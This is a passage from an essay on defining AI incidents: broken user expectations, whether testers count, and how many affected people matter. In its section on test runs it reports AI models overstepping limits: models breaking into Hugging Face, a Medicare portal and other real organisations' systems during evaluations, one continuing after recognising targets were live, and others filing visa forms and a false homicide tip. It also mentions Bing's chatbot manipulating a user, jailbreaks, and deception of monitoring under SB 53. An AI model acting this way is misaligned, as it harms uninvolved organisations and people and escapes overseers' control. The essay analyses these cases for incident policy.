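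The results also depend on how researchers ask. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 75.8% had heard that companies use chats to train their models. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 weekly users and found that most were unaware of this. They drew these users from a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults screened in summer 2024. Part of the difference may be because Malki and colleagues defined model training at the start of their questionnaire and over 70% of their participants had a degree.

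More recent American figures are closer to the pessimistic result. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026, 53% didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25% knew that law enforcement can subpoena chats. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, and PPC Land (2026) notes that the company ran the survey itself and didn't weight the results.

Tran and colleagues asked what people consider appropriate, which is a more useful question for setting a standard. They gave each of 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios in which someone shared the user's conversations. The scenarios varied at random in seven respects, including who received the data and why. Participants rated how appropriate and how concerning each scenario was, giving 9,000 judgements on each scale.

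Only three things made a detectable difference: whether the user had consented, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether someone had removed identifying details. It didn't seem to matter whether the recipient was a hospital or a big technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising. This fits poorly with contextual integrity, which treats the recipient as one of the main features of an exchange. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to sharing no matter who receives the data, or that the scenarios missed the distinctions people care about.

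If the result holds up, it would simplify an incident rule. A reviewer could mostly check whether the company had asked permission and removed names, without deciding whether a chatbot is more like a doctor or a search engine. But these surveys are all about data, so they don't show whether ordinary users expect a chatbot to disagree with them, or a coding assistant to stay out of a folder.

### Companies shape what people expect

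Critics say expectation tests are circular. Companies shape what people expect, so a company could make almost any practice acceptable by doing it openly for long enough. The *Katz* test in privacy law also relies on expectations and has the same problem. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court imagined a government that announced on national television that it would enter homes without a warrant. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, but they would hardly have lost their right to it.

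The same thing could happen with chatbots. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of AI developers' privacy policies, found that Microsoft and Meta may combine chats with data from their other products to train models. That would probably surprise many users today. In a few years it might seem normal, and a test based only on what users predict would then no longer count it as a broken expectation.

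Some of this circularity is harmless. A company changes customers' expectations fairly if it explains a practice clearly before they choose its product and they have a real alternative. The circularity is worrying when people don't see the explanation or have no real alternative.

The law deals fairly well with explanations that people don't see. The FTC doesn't let fine print correct a misleading headline, and the European Commission rejects disclosures hidden in terms and conditions. Product liability law goes further. Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards* explains that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, because the test is what the public at large is entitled to expect. The EU's product liability directive also prevents manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person.

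When people have no alternative, the standard has to come from a source the company doesn't control. This could be a legal duty, as in Article 7, or the established norms of a setting such as medicine. The Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in *Smith*, where it said that if the government had manipulated what people expected, judges would need a normative inquiry into what people *ought* to be able to expect. The circularity objection therefore seems decisive against a standard based only on what people predict, but much weaker against one based on what they are entitled to expect.

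### Getting used to failure

Expectations can also fall without any company trying to lower them. Many people have now seen a chatbot make something up, and the FTC considers the public's familiarity with a product, among other factors. An airline could more easily argue today than in 2022 that no sensible traveller trusts a chatbot about refunds. If reviewers accepted this argument, recorded incidents could fall because frequent failures had lowered expectations.

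DLA Piper reports that, under the Commission's approach to Article 50, general awareness of chatbots isn't enough to make it obvious that a particular conversation is with one. Similarly, a traveller may know that chatbots make mistakes but have no way to tell that a particular answer about a fare is wrong.

People can also predict bad treatment without accepting it. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, participants tended to doubt that their ChatGPT conversations would stay private, yet they objected to sharing personal data in return for better features. In a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, reported by The Next Web (2026), 71% agreed that AI will make their personal data less secure, but it would be wrong to treat that answer as permission.

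Experience should still affect the standard, since people know that chatbots occasionally get a train time wrong. A sensible compromise would let experience lower the expectation that a system avoids ordinary mistakes, but not the expectation that it does what its provider promised and what the law requires.

### Children and people in distress

The average user is typically a reasonably calm adult. A standard based on that user's expectations could excuse a chatbot that misleads a lonely 12-year-old or encourages a man in crisis to hurt himself.

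Most of the legal tests can adjust for this. The FTC's test changes with the target group, and the EU's product liability directive mentions the specific needs of intended users. The law firm Gleiss Lutz explains that the standard for what is "obvious" under Article 50 is particularly high if the target group includes minors, elderly people or people with disabilities.

These adjustments work best for products with a definite audience, such as a talking toy. A general-purpose chatbot is for almost everyone, so its provider can say that it never targeted children. The FTC's wording could still cover some of these cases, because it also applies to a practice that primarily "affects" a particular group. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that, under the draft guidelines, companies had to judge a chatbot disclosure by an average member of the target audience, but a deepfake by the mixed audience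 that would actually see it. The deepfake approach would suit incident reports about chatbots better, since it starts from who actually uses the system.

Reviewers can't judge every answer by what the most vulnerable person would expect, because almost any ambiguous answer would then break somebody's expectation. They could instead consider what the user had revealed. If she has told the chatbot that she is 12, the standard should be what a reasonable 12-year-old would expect. Someone who has said that he wants to die is entitled to more care than someone asking about train times.

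This would not protect a child who never mentions her age. The FTC's rule about a significant minority would protect her if enough other children misunderstood the product in the same way, but the policy statement doesn't specify how many are enough.

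## Does it count if the person affected was testing the system?

A tester who deliberately makes a system misbehave usually gets the result they expected, so no expectation is broken. But a customer's expectation can still be broken even if she suspected that a company would break its promise and checked. Neither can consent on behalf of other people. This became important in 2026, when test runs by OpenAI and Anthropic reached organisations that had never agreed to take part.

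### Expecting a failure and agreeing to one

A red-teamer knowingly tries to make a system fail, usually with the provider's permission. If she coaxes a chatbot into insulting her, she has got what she wanted, so it would be strange to say that the chatbot had disappointed her. Counting her success as an incident would also distort the records. A company with 500 red-teamers would look far more dangerous than a competitor with none, and it could improve its figures by ending the tests.

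The argument for counting a red-teamer's result is that the same failure could later affect an ordinary user. If a coding assistant rewrites a practice folder that a red-teamer told it to leave alone, it may later do the same to a customer's thesis. How likely this is depends on what the red-teamer typed. Ordinary users will probably encounter a failure that follows a plain instruction. They are much less likely to encounter one that took 300 attempts and a paragraph of deliberate nonsense, although an attacker might reproduce it.

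These arguments don't really conflict, since a tester can find excellent evidence that a product is unsafe without being harmed herself. The argument for exclusion concerns only whether she was harmed, not whether her finding is evidence of a hazard.

But the exclusion shouldn't cover everyone who expected trouble. Suppose a journalist doubts that a note-taking app really deletes its recordings. She signs up, records a meeting, then asks the company for a copy of her data, and the copy includes the recording. Although she predicted this, the company still broke the promise it made to all its customers, and she never agreed to let it keep the recording. The red-teamer's case is different because she consented to the insult, not because she expected it.

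| What happens | Did the tester suffer harm? | Is it evidence about other users? |
|---|---|---|
| A red-teamer coaxes a chatbot into insulting her | No, because she asked for it | Weak, unless ordinary conversations end the same way |
| A coding assistant rewrites a practice folder it should have left alone | No, because the folder was there for the test | Strong |
| The same assistant also deletes the red-teamer's family photos | Yes, because she had only agreed to risk the practice folder | Strong |
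| The note-taking app keeps the journalist's recording | Yes, if a broken promise counts as harm | Very strong, because the app probably keeps everyone's |

"Hazard" may be too weak a word for what the journalist found. If the app treats all its customers alike, it has already broken the same promise to sincere users, and hers is just the first case anyone has noticed.

### Testers who sue

American courts have dealt with a similar problem. In 1978, Havens Realty told Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, that it had no apartments available near Richmond, Virginia, but told R. Kent Willis, who was white, that it did. Neither wanted to rent. They were testers for a fair housing organisation, which sent people of different races to the same landlords to compare the answers.

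The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to tell "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Coleman, a tester, could sue over such a lie. Justice Brennan wrote that a tester may have approached the agent "fully expecting" false information, but that this "does not negate the simple fact of injury". Willis, a tester with the same motive, couldn't sue on that ground because the company had told him the truth.

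The ruling depended on the wording of the statute. Brennan pointed out that a neighbouring provision on refusals to rent requires a "bona fide offer", which a tester with no intention of renting would struggle to show. Legislators can therefore protect everyone who receives a false statement or only people who meant to act on it. An incident rule could likewise cover either group.

*Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023) gave the Supreme Court a chance to revisit whether testers can sue. Deborah Laufer had sued hundreds of hotels for leaving disability access information off their booking websites, though she did not plan to stay at them. She dropped her claims before the Court ruled, and it dismissed the case as moot. Justice Thomas would have decided that she had no standing.

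Some plaintiffs now visit websites to check whether the sites track visitors, then sue under California's wiretapping law, which allows damages of $5,000 per violation. These suits have had mixed results. In *Rodriguez v. Autotrader.com* (2025), a federal judge in California dismissed one tester's claims, reasoning that someone who goes looking for privacy violations cannot reasonably expect privacy.

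That seems to conflict with *Havens*, but the legal rights are different. Coleman had a right to a truthful answer whatever she believed beforehand. Many privacy claims depend on an expectation of privacy, so a plaintiff's suspicions can count against her, as under the first half of the *Katz* test. For AI incidents, the *Havens* approach is the better model wherever a company has made a promise. Someone who expects the company to break its promise hasn't agreed to the breach, and a rule that excluded people with suspicions would exclude those most likely to discover one.

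### How incident rules treat tests

The AI Incident Database comes close to excluding tests altogether. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to presume that benchmark failures, model errors and made-up answers are not incidents if they "remain inside testing or private drafting" and nobody uses them for anything consequential. They apply a similar presumption to security demonstrations that cause no harm or credible near harm outside the demonstration. Both kinds of report can still enter the database as "issues".

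This treats the red-teamer sensibly, since her finding still counts as evidence of a hazard but not as an incident. The wording also concerns where the failure stayed, not who was using the system. The journalist's recording is on a live company server, so the exclusion doesn't clearly cover it. Her case would still have to meet the database's harm threshold, but her privacy claim might be enough.

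The framework from CSET, the research centre at Georgetown University, keeps tests in view and classifies them. Its annotators label cases that are already in the database. According to the AI Incident Database's page on the framework, they answer four separate questions about testing:

- Did developers, producers or researchers run a test in controlled conditions?
- Did they run one in operational conditions?
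- Did users run a test in controlled conditions?
- Did users run one in operational conditions?

If a user ran the test, the answer to both questions about developers is "no". A customer's experiment with a product is therefore classified differently from a test in the company's own laboratory, even if both use the same words. The answers appear to contribute to a judgement, based on eight questions, about whether harm could be expected where the incident occurred. They don't by themselves determine whether harm occurred.

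The definitions are inconsistent, though. The definition for the question about developers' tests in operational conditions requires *controlled* conditions for a "yes", but then requires a "no" if the conditions are controlled. The definition for the question about users' tests in controlled conditions gives controlled conditions as a reason for both a "yes" and a "no". The titles of the questions about developers mention researchers, but the definitions mention journalists instead. An annotator can probably guess what CSET meant, but two annotators could easily classify a journalist's experiment with a public chatbot differently.

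California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, mentions testing in one of its four definitions of a "critical safety incident". That definition covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

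Developers deliberately give models opportunities to deceive them because they would rather discover deception in a test than in real use. The exception is justified because, if every successful deception in a test counted as a critical safety incident, companies would have a reason to run fewer of these tests or make them easier to pass.

The exception is also much narrower than one for all testing. Suppose a developer is measuring how well a model writes code and discovers that the model has falsified its activity records to avoid monitoring. The exception doesn't seem to apply, because the evaluation wasn't designed to elicit deception. The law's other three definitions all require actual harm, such as death or injury after a loss of control, and have no exception for evaluations.

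People could still disagree about the word "designed". After an embarrassing result, a company might say that it always meant a broad safety evaluation to bring out deception as well. A test plan dated before the run would help settle this. Without one, an outsider would have to rely on the company's recollection of its intentions.

### Consent to a real-world test

The EU's AI Act mostly doesn't apply to testing AI systems before they go on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Article 60 sets rules for real-world trials of certain high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval, which can be tacit. A trial can last six months and be extended once for another six. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

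Article 61 requires the provider to obtain informed consent from the people taking part, whom the Act calls subjects. Before they agree, they must receive clear information about:

- the purpose of the test and any inconvenience it may cause;
- its conditions, including how long they will be involved;
- their right to refuse or withdraw without giving a reason;
- how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded;
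- the test's identification number and a contact for further information.

The provider must date and document the consent and give each subject a copy. A subject who withdraws can have her personal data deleted.

Consenting to such a trial doesn't stop a resulting injury from counting as an incident. Unlike a red-teamer, an applicant who agrees to let experimental software rank her wants the job, and she is entitled to fair treatment. Article 60 requires providers to report serious incidents that they identify during real-world tests. They must also fix the problem immediately or suspend the test until they have done so, and they remain liable for any damage under the usual laws.

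As an exception, police can test a system without the subjects' consent if asking for it would prevent the test. The test and its outcome must then have no negative effect on the subjects, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards. These requirements are demanding, but the subjects can't easily check whether the police have met them.

These rules suit a planned trial in which the provider knows who will take part, but they are much less useful when the system being tested affects someone the provider never thought to ask.

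### Test runs that reached outsiders

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a review the company began in response. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic examined more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems while attempting practice hacking exercises.

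The organisations had not volunteered for any testing. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that they hadn't detected the activity themselves, and that one had not been contacted when Anthropic published its account. But CyberScoop reports that two of the three hadn't noticed the activity.

CyberScoop describes how three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and continued the attack. Mythos 5 noticed similar signs but concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the system's date was in 2026. The third, an unreleased model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The difference between Opus and Mythos matters to anyone studying how models behave, but an organisation suffered the same intrusion whichever of them broke in. A test of consent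 should therefore depend on who had agreed to take part, not on what the model believed.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to give a timeline of the Australian case. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was doing an ordinary research task on medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It also created a small test file on the server.

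OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public in September, he also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". OpenAI's security team had documented the case internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the event.

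The third case involved less technical skill. In October, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model under test had submitted visa applications through the form on the department's public website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites an official who counted one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the official said that nobody had hacked its systems. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that the 20 applications were incomplete.

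Another Claude model invented a tip about an unsolved homicide and sent it to the Philadelphia police. Its task was to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions prohibited several kinds of action, such as creating accounts, but not submitting forms. The police flagged the tip as spam and didn't pass it on for investigation. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

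Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the form submissions and some other cases, and describes their real-world impact as "minimal". That may be accurate, but the police and the State Department still weren't participants in the test.

None of these events stayed inside testing, so the AI Incident Database's presumption against test failures shouldn't exclude them. An editor would still need to find harm. That is fairly easy for the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare, because unauthorised access to an organisation's systems is a clear intrusion even if no patient or customer suffers. The visa applications are much closer to ordinary friction, unless they took up a significant amount of officials' time.

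The homicide tip is the hardest case, and an editor could reasonably decide either way. The police filter was outside the AI system, so it could be the kind of external factor that makes a failure a near harm. But the chain of events must also have been readily capable of causing harm. The tip reported a sighting of someone matching "the description", but the web page contained no description, so it is hard to see whom detectives could have wrongly suspected. They might still have wasted a few hours or upset the victim's family by following it up.

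These organisations weren't using the AI systems, so strictly speaking the events broke no *user's* expectation. But their complaint is arguably stronger than a user's, because a user has chosen the product and accepted some of its risks. The Philadelphia police had only put a form online for people with information about a murder. An incident rule that exempts tests should therefore exempt only effects on people who agreed to the test. The White House's AI task force made no exception for testing when it demanded that companies disclose incidents involving their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces that demand to the visa applications. The demand doesn't settle whether any law required companies to report the test runs.

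### Journalists, curious users and unpaid researchers

Many people who test AI systems aren't professionals, and some are partly sincere. In February 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose spent about two hours talking to a preview version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, deliberately pushing it with questions about its hidden desires. The chatbot declared its love for him and tried to persuade him that he was unhappily married. He wrote that the conversation unsettled him so deeply that he had trouble sleeping.

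Roose was testing the chatbot and had asked for strange answers, so he had little reason to complain about most of them. But he hadn't asked it to attack his marriage, and it continued after he tried to change the subject. Asking what he had consented to at each point makes more sense than classifying the whole conversation as a test. A reviewer could treat the early answers as results he had sought and the later ones as a failure he happened to witness.

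Sometimes a user is obviously testing the system. In 2023, a man instructed a California car dealership's chatbot to agree with everything a customer said, then got it to accept an offer of $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. The chatbot made a false commitment, as Air Canada's did to Jake Moffatt, but the man clearly didn't rely on it. His test shows that customers could manipulate the chatbot, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot would quote a false price to someone who just wanted a car.

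Some people want to use a system and also to test it. In *Byars v. Hot Topic* (2023), another lawsuit over tracking in California, the complaint said the plaintiff had "dual motivations" for using a clothing shop's online chat. It claimed she was interested in the products and was also a "tester" checking whether the company respected privacy law. One can doubt this, given how many similar lawsuits her lawyers had filed, but the combination is plausible. A parent might try a homework chatbot with a few rude questions before letting her son use it. If the company then misuses her data, the fact that she was testing the chatbot doesn't excuse it.

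Unpaid researchers raise a different problem because they often work without the company's permission. This may breach the terms of service and put them at legal risk, but it doesn't change what they have consented to. A researcher who sends a chatbot prompts designed to produce hate speech has sought the hate speech, whether or not the company invited her. If the chatbot instead reveals another customer's address, the harm falls on that customer, who has agreed to nothing. (Companies that pay for such discoveries through bounty programmes tend to reward exactly this kind of finding.)

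### Inferring intent from logs

If a rule treats testers differently, someone has to identify them. Professional red-teamers are easy to identify because the company can give them labelled accounts. For everyone else, the company would have to infer intent from records of what they did, such as copying a well-known jailbreak, sending the same request in 40 slightly different forms, or using obviously fake names and payment details.

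None of these signs is reliable. A good tester imitates an ordinary customer to learn what customers will experience, so her conversation may look entirely sincere. Sincere users can also look like testers. People rephrase a question when the first answer is useless, and someone in distress may ask again and again.

It is especially risky to accept a user's claim that a request is for fiction. Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide, reportedly got around some of ChatGPT's safeguards by saying that his questions were for a story. OpenAI has argued in court that he broke its terms of use by bypassing its protections. Whatever that means for the company's liability, a filter that excluded role-play and attempts to avoid safeguards could have treated his conversations as tests and left them out of the record.

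Even an accurate filter for testers can exclude many sincere users. Suppose that 5% of 100,000 conversations come from testers, and that a filter flags 90% of the testers and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 4,500 conversations with testers and 4,750 with sincere users, so more than half of the exclusions would be mistakes. Now suppose that the chatbot failed badly in 1,000 of these conversations, half of them with testers. If the company applied the filter only to those failures, the filter would flag 450 conversations with testers and 25 with sincere users, so only about 5% of the exclusions would be mistakes. A company that publishes an error rate should therefore also publish its estimate of how many testers were in the sample.

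Dismissing a sincere user as a tester is harder to fix than accepting a tester as sincere. A false incident stays in the record, where someone can later correct it, but a dismissed case disappears and probably nobody will look at it again. This favours treating people as sincere unless there is good evidence that they sought the specific behaviour they got. Leaving the decision entirely to the provider would be unwise, because it has an obvious interest in finding that its unhappy customers were only testing.

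Searching old conversations for signs of intent could itself break an expectation, because many users don't know that a company's staff may read their chats. If the user has complained, the reviewer can ask her what she was trying to do. She might lie, but her answer will often be more informative than the number of times she rephrased a question.

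## How many people must be affected?

One affected person should be enough to make an event an AI incident. The number of people affected is more useful for deciding how quickly a company must report the event and whom it must tell. Existing thresholds vary widely, and the same failure can look tiny or widespread depending on whether it is measured in requests, users or percentages.

### From one person to 100,000

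The AI Incident Database has no minimum number of people who must be affected. Atherton and McGregor write that harm may affect a single individual, and they warn editors not to "use scale as a substitute for harm". An outage becomes an incident only if it has a serious effect, such as interrupting emergency care, no matter how many people complain about it.

Under American health data rules, the number of people affected determines who must be told about a breach and when. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009) requires a hospital to tell every affected patient within 60 days of discovering a breach, even if there is only one. If the breach involves 500 or more people, the hospital must notify the federal government at the same time. It logs smaller breaches and reports them to the government after the end of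 the year. If a breach involves more than 500 residents of one state, the hospital must also tell prominent media there.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers technology failures at banks and other financial firms. Under DORA, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets a client threshold of more than 10% of the clients using a service, or more than 100,000 of them. Firms must report "major" incidents, which are those that affect a critical service and normally pass two thresholds. The client threshold can be one of the two, and others include lasting more than 24 hours and costing the firm over €100,000. An incident that passes two other thresholds can therefore be major however few clients it affects.

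California's SB 53 sets a far higher threshold in its definition of catastrophic risk, which affects two of its four kinds of critical safety incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, explain that more than 50 people must be killed or seriously injured, or property damage must exceed $1 billion. They note that a cyber breach could cause documented psychological harm among 10,000 users and still fall below both thresholds. New York's RAISE Act once had a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident.

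| Rule | Threshold | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | One person | Whether an event can be an incident, if there was also harm or near harm |
| US health-data rules | 500 people | Whether the federal government hears promptly or in a yearly report |
| US health-data rules | More than 500 residents of one state | Whether the media must hear |
| DORA | More than 10% of a service's clients, or more than 100,000 | Whether the incident meets one of the conditions for compulsory reporting |
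| SB 53's catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Whether a risk is catastrophic |

Ranking these rules by their numbers alone would be misleading because they count different things. SB 53 counts casualties, while DORA counts clients who couldn't use a service or suffered some other adverse effect. In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court's view of what counts as an injury reduced a class of 8,185 people to 1,853.

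A rule for broken expectations would have to make the same choice. Suppose the note-taking app has 50,000 customers and keeps all their recordings, and a contractor listens to 12 of them. The number of people affected is 50,000 if we count everyone to whom the company broke its promise, but at most a few dozen, depending on who was speaking, if we count only those whose private speech a stranger heard. The larger number is the right one for a broken promise, but the smaller one should appear beside it so that a regulator can judge how bad the consequences were.

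### Small harms to many people

The FTC sets no minimum number of people affected. Besides deceptive practices, it can act against "unfair" ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. In its policy statement on unfairness, the FTC says it isn't concerned with trivial or speculative harms, but that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial.

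The pest control company Orkin promised customers a fixed annual fee for as long as they owned their homes, then raised the fee on about 207,000 contracts. The increases brought in more than $7 million over four years, an average of about $34 per contract. In *Orkin Exterminating Co. v. FTC* (1988), an appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that they caused substantial injury.

This principle would help with a paid chatbot whose provider quietly sends half the questions to a cheaper model. If each of 10 million subscribers loses $1 as a result, nobody is likely to complain, but their losses total $10 million. Editors at the AI Incident Database would probably class this as ordinary friction unless they treated the overcharge as a financial loss.

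The FTC's principle doesn't really contradict the database's warning about scale, because small losses add up only if each person has lost something. If a free chatbot does the same thing and its users lose no money, the total financial loss is zero however many users it has. Someone must decide whether the broken expectation is itself a harm before counting the people affected.

### Counts and rates

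OpenAI's chief executive had already said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users when Raicu discussed the company's estimates of mental health emergencies in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. A failure that affected 1 in 100,000 of those users would affect 8,000 people.

A failure that affects 8,000 people is 16 times the 500-person threshold for health data. If those people are only 0.001% of a service's users, the failure still falls far below DORA's 10% threshold, and it also falls short of DORA's threshold of 100,000 clients. A small counselling app that lets down 300 of its 2,000 users, or 15%, passes the 10% threshold but not the 500-person one. The European Commission chose a percentage to suit financial firms of different sizes, then added the fixed number mainly for large firms, where a significant number of clients can be a small share of the total.

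Companies rarely know exactly how many people a failure affected, because they can't examine every conversation. They can check a random sample, but finding no failures in it doesn't rule out failures among other users. If a company with 800 million users checks 100,000 of them at random and finds no failures, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100,000, or 24,000 people.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that one random user has had no failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 100,000 of them have had none is (1 − *p*) to the power of 100,000. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, this is about 5%. Any higher rate would make a sample with no failures less likely, so statisticians treat 3 in 100,000 as the upper limit at 95% confidence. The "rule of three" approximates this limit as three divided by the sample size.

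At the original rate of 1 in 100,000, the company would find no failures about 37% of the time, even though 8,000 people had experienced one. The company would need a much larger sample to rule out 500 or more affected people. Because 500 out of 800 million is 1 in 1.6 million, it would have to check about 4.8 million users and find no failures.

These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles to 48,000 people for the clean sample of 100,000. The sample must also be random. Conversations that users have flagged are useful for finding failures but not for estimating how common they are.

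### Requests or users?

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. The first sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could make the system discard the most likely next token. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives several measures of the first bug:

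| What Anthropic counted | Share affected |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 requests when the bug began on 5 August | About 0.8% |
| Sonnet 4 requests at the peak on 31 August | 16% |
| Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service, at their peak | 0.18% |
| Requests through Google's cloud service | Less than 0.0004% |
| Users of Claude Code, a coding tool, with at least one misrouted message | About 30% |

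InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) specifies that the 16% figure is for the worst hour. On 9 September, before Anthropic published these figures, the status notice *Model output quality* (2025) described the bug as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was fair for most of the period, but few customers reading it would have guessed that the bug had reached nearly a third of Claude Code users.

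The share of users affected can be much larger than the share of requests affected because each user sends many requests. If 1,000 users each send 100 requests and 0.8% of the requests go to the wrong server, 800 requests are misrouted. If these errors occur at random, about 552 users (55%) get at least one. If they instead keep affecting the same users, all 800 requests could come from just eight people (0.8%), who would get only bad answers.

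Claude's bug was somewhere in between. Anthropic explains that its routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some people were therefore affected much more than average. The 30% figure covers only Claude Code users and the 0.8% figure covers Sonnet 4 requests generally, so the total number of people affected can't be calculated from them.

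Users are usually the better unit for a broken expectation, because users hold the expectations. But a count of users treats someone who got one odd answer the same as someone whose coding assistant was unreliable for two weeks. A useful report would give both the number of users and how often each one experienced the failure.

Whether a company has to report an incident could depend on whether the rule counts clients or transactions. If a rule like DORA's applied to AI products, the first bug would pass the 10% client threshold for Claude Code, and it lasted well over 24 hours. Someone would still have to argue that a coding tool is a critical service. DORA's transaction threshold is 10% of a firm's daily average, so one hour at 16% would not be enough to pass it. The AI Incident Database would presumably exclude the bugs as degraded performance.

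### Harms that single cases don't show

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether the criteria for escalating AI incidents detect the cases they should. They drew up eight criteria from AI laws and from older rules in finance, public health and other fields, then arranged them as a flowchart. The first question is whether AI was a cause. Later questions cover immediate dangers (such as help with chemical or biological weapons), links to earlier incidents, the severity of the harm and whether it crossed borders. An incident is marked "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if it needs information sharing or other support, or "discard".

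They worked through ten documented cases, asking at each step what the available evidence would have triggered. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change. The outcomes were:

- **Escalate (five cases):** a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code, sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm from chatbots, a Russian influence campaign, and the seeding of AI training data with pro-Kremlin falsehoods.
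- **Alert (two cases):** an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.
- **Discard (three cases):** an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement, military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

The framework worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, but was harder to apply to harms that build up from many small cases. Grok, for example, was producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score only 2 or 3 on their five-point severity scale, below the 4 needed to count as severe. An assessor who scored the images one at a time could therefore follow the rules correctly and discard them all.

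It is also often impossible to say whether a particular person would have become delusional without a chatbot. In a large group, researchers may at least be able to compare how often delusions occur among people who use chatbots in different ways.

The framework groups incidents that share a root cause and assesses each group as a whole. The deepfakes and the psychological harm were escalated this way, although the explanation isn't entirely consistent. Gomez and colleagues say that both groups passed the severity test, but also that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to combine these scores.

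The study is better evidence that this kind of assessment is difficult than that current laws fail in practice. Gomez and colleagues tested their own framework on ten cases they chose, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently. Their criticism of the EU's AI Act and SB 53 rests mainly on reading the laws. It is still reasonable, since SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and, according to Gomez and colleagues, has no provision for adding incidents together.

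Under DORA, a financial firm must treat several minor incidents as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the usual criteria for a major incident. Most firms must check for such patterns every month. A similar rule would suit a support bot that gives each customer a slightly different false answer about refunds, because no single answer matters much but the same faulty bot produced them all.

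However, the root cause would have to be fairly specific. "Language models make things up" is arguably the root cause of every false answer from every chatbot, so accepting it would group all those answers into a single incident that never ends.

### Reporting an abnormal change

Some harms are ongoing, with low severity across a large population and no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions". If a law requires a report whenever such a harm is present, the company has to report constantly and the reports become meaningless, but without that requirement the harm never appears in the reports.

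In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people a week. Such signs appeared in 0.01% of messages, so the rate is seven times higher when counted by user than by message.

Gomez and colleagues round the number to 500,000 and describe it as also covering suicidal ideation. But OpenAI separately estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some users are in both groups, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

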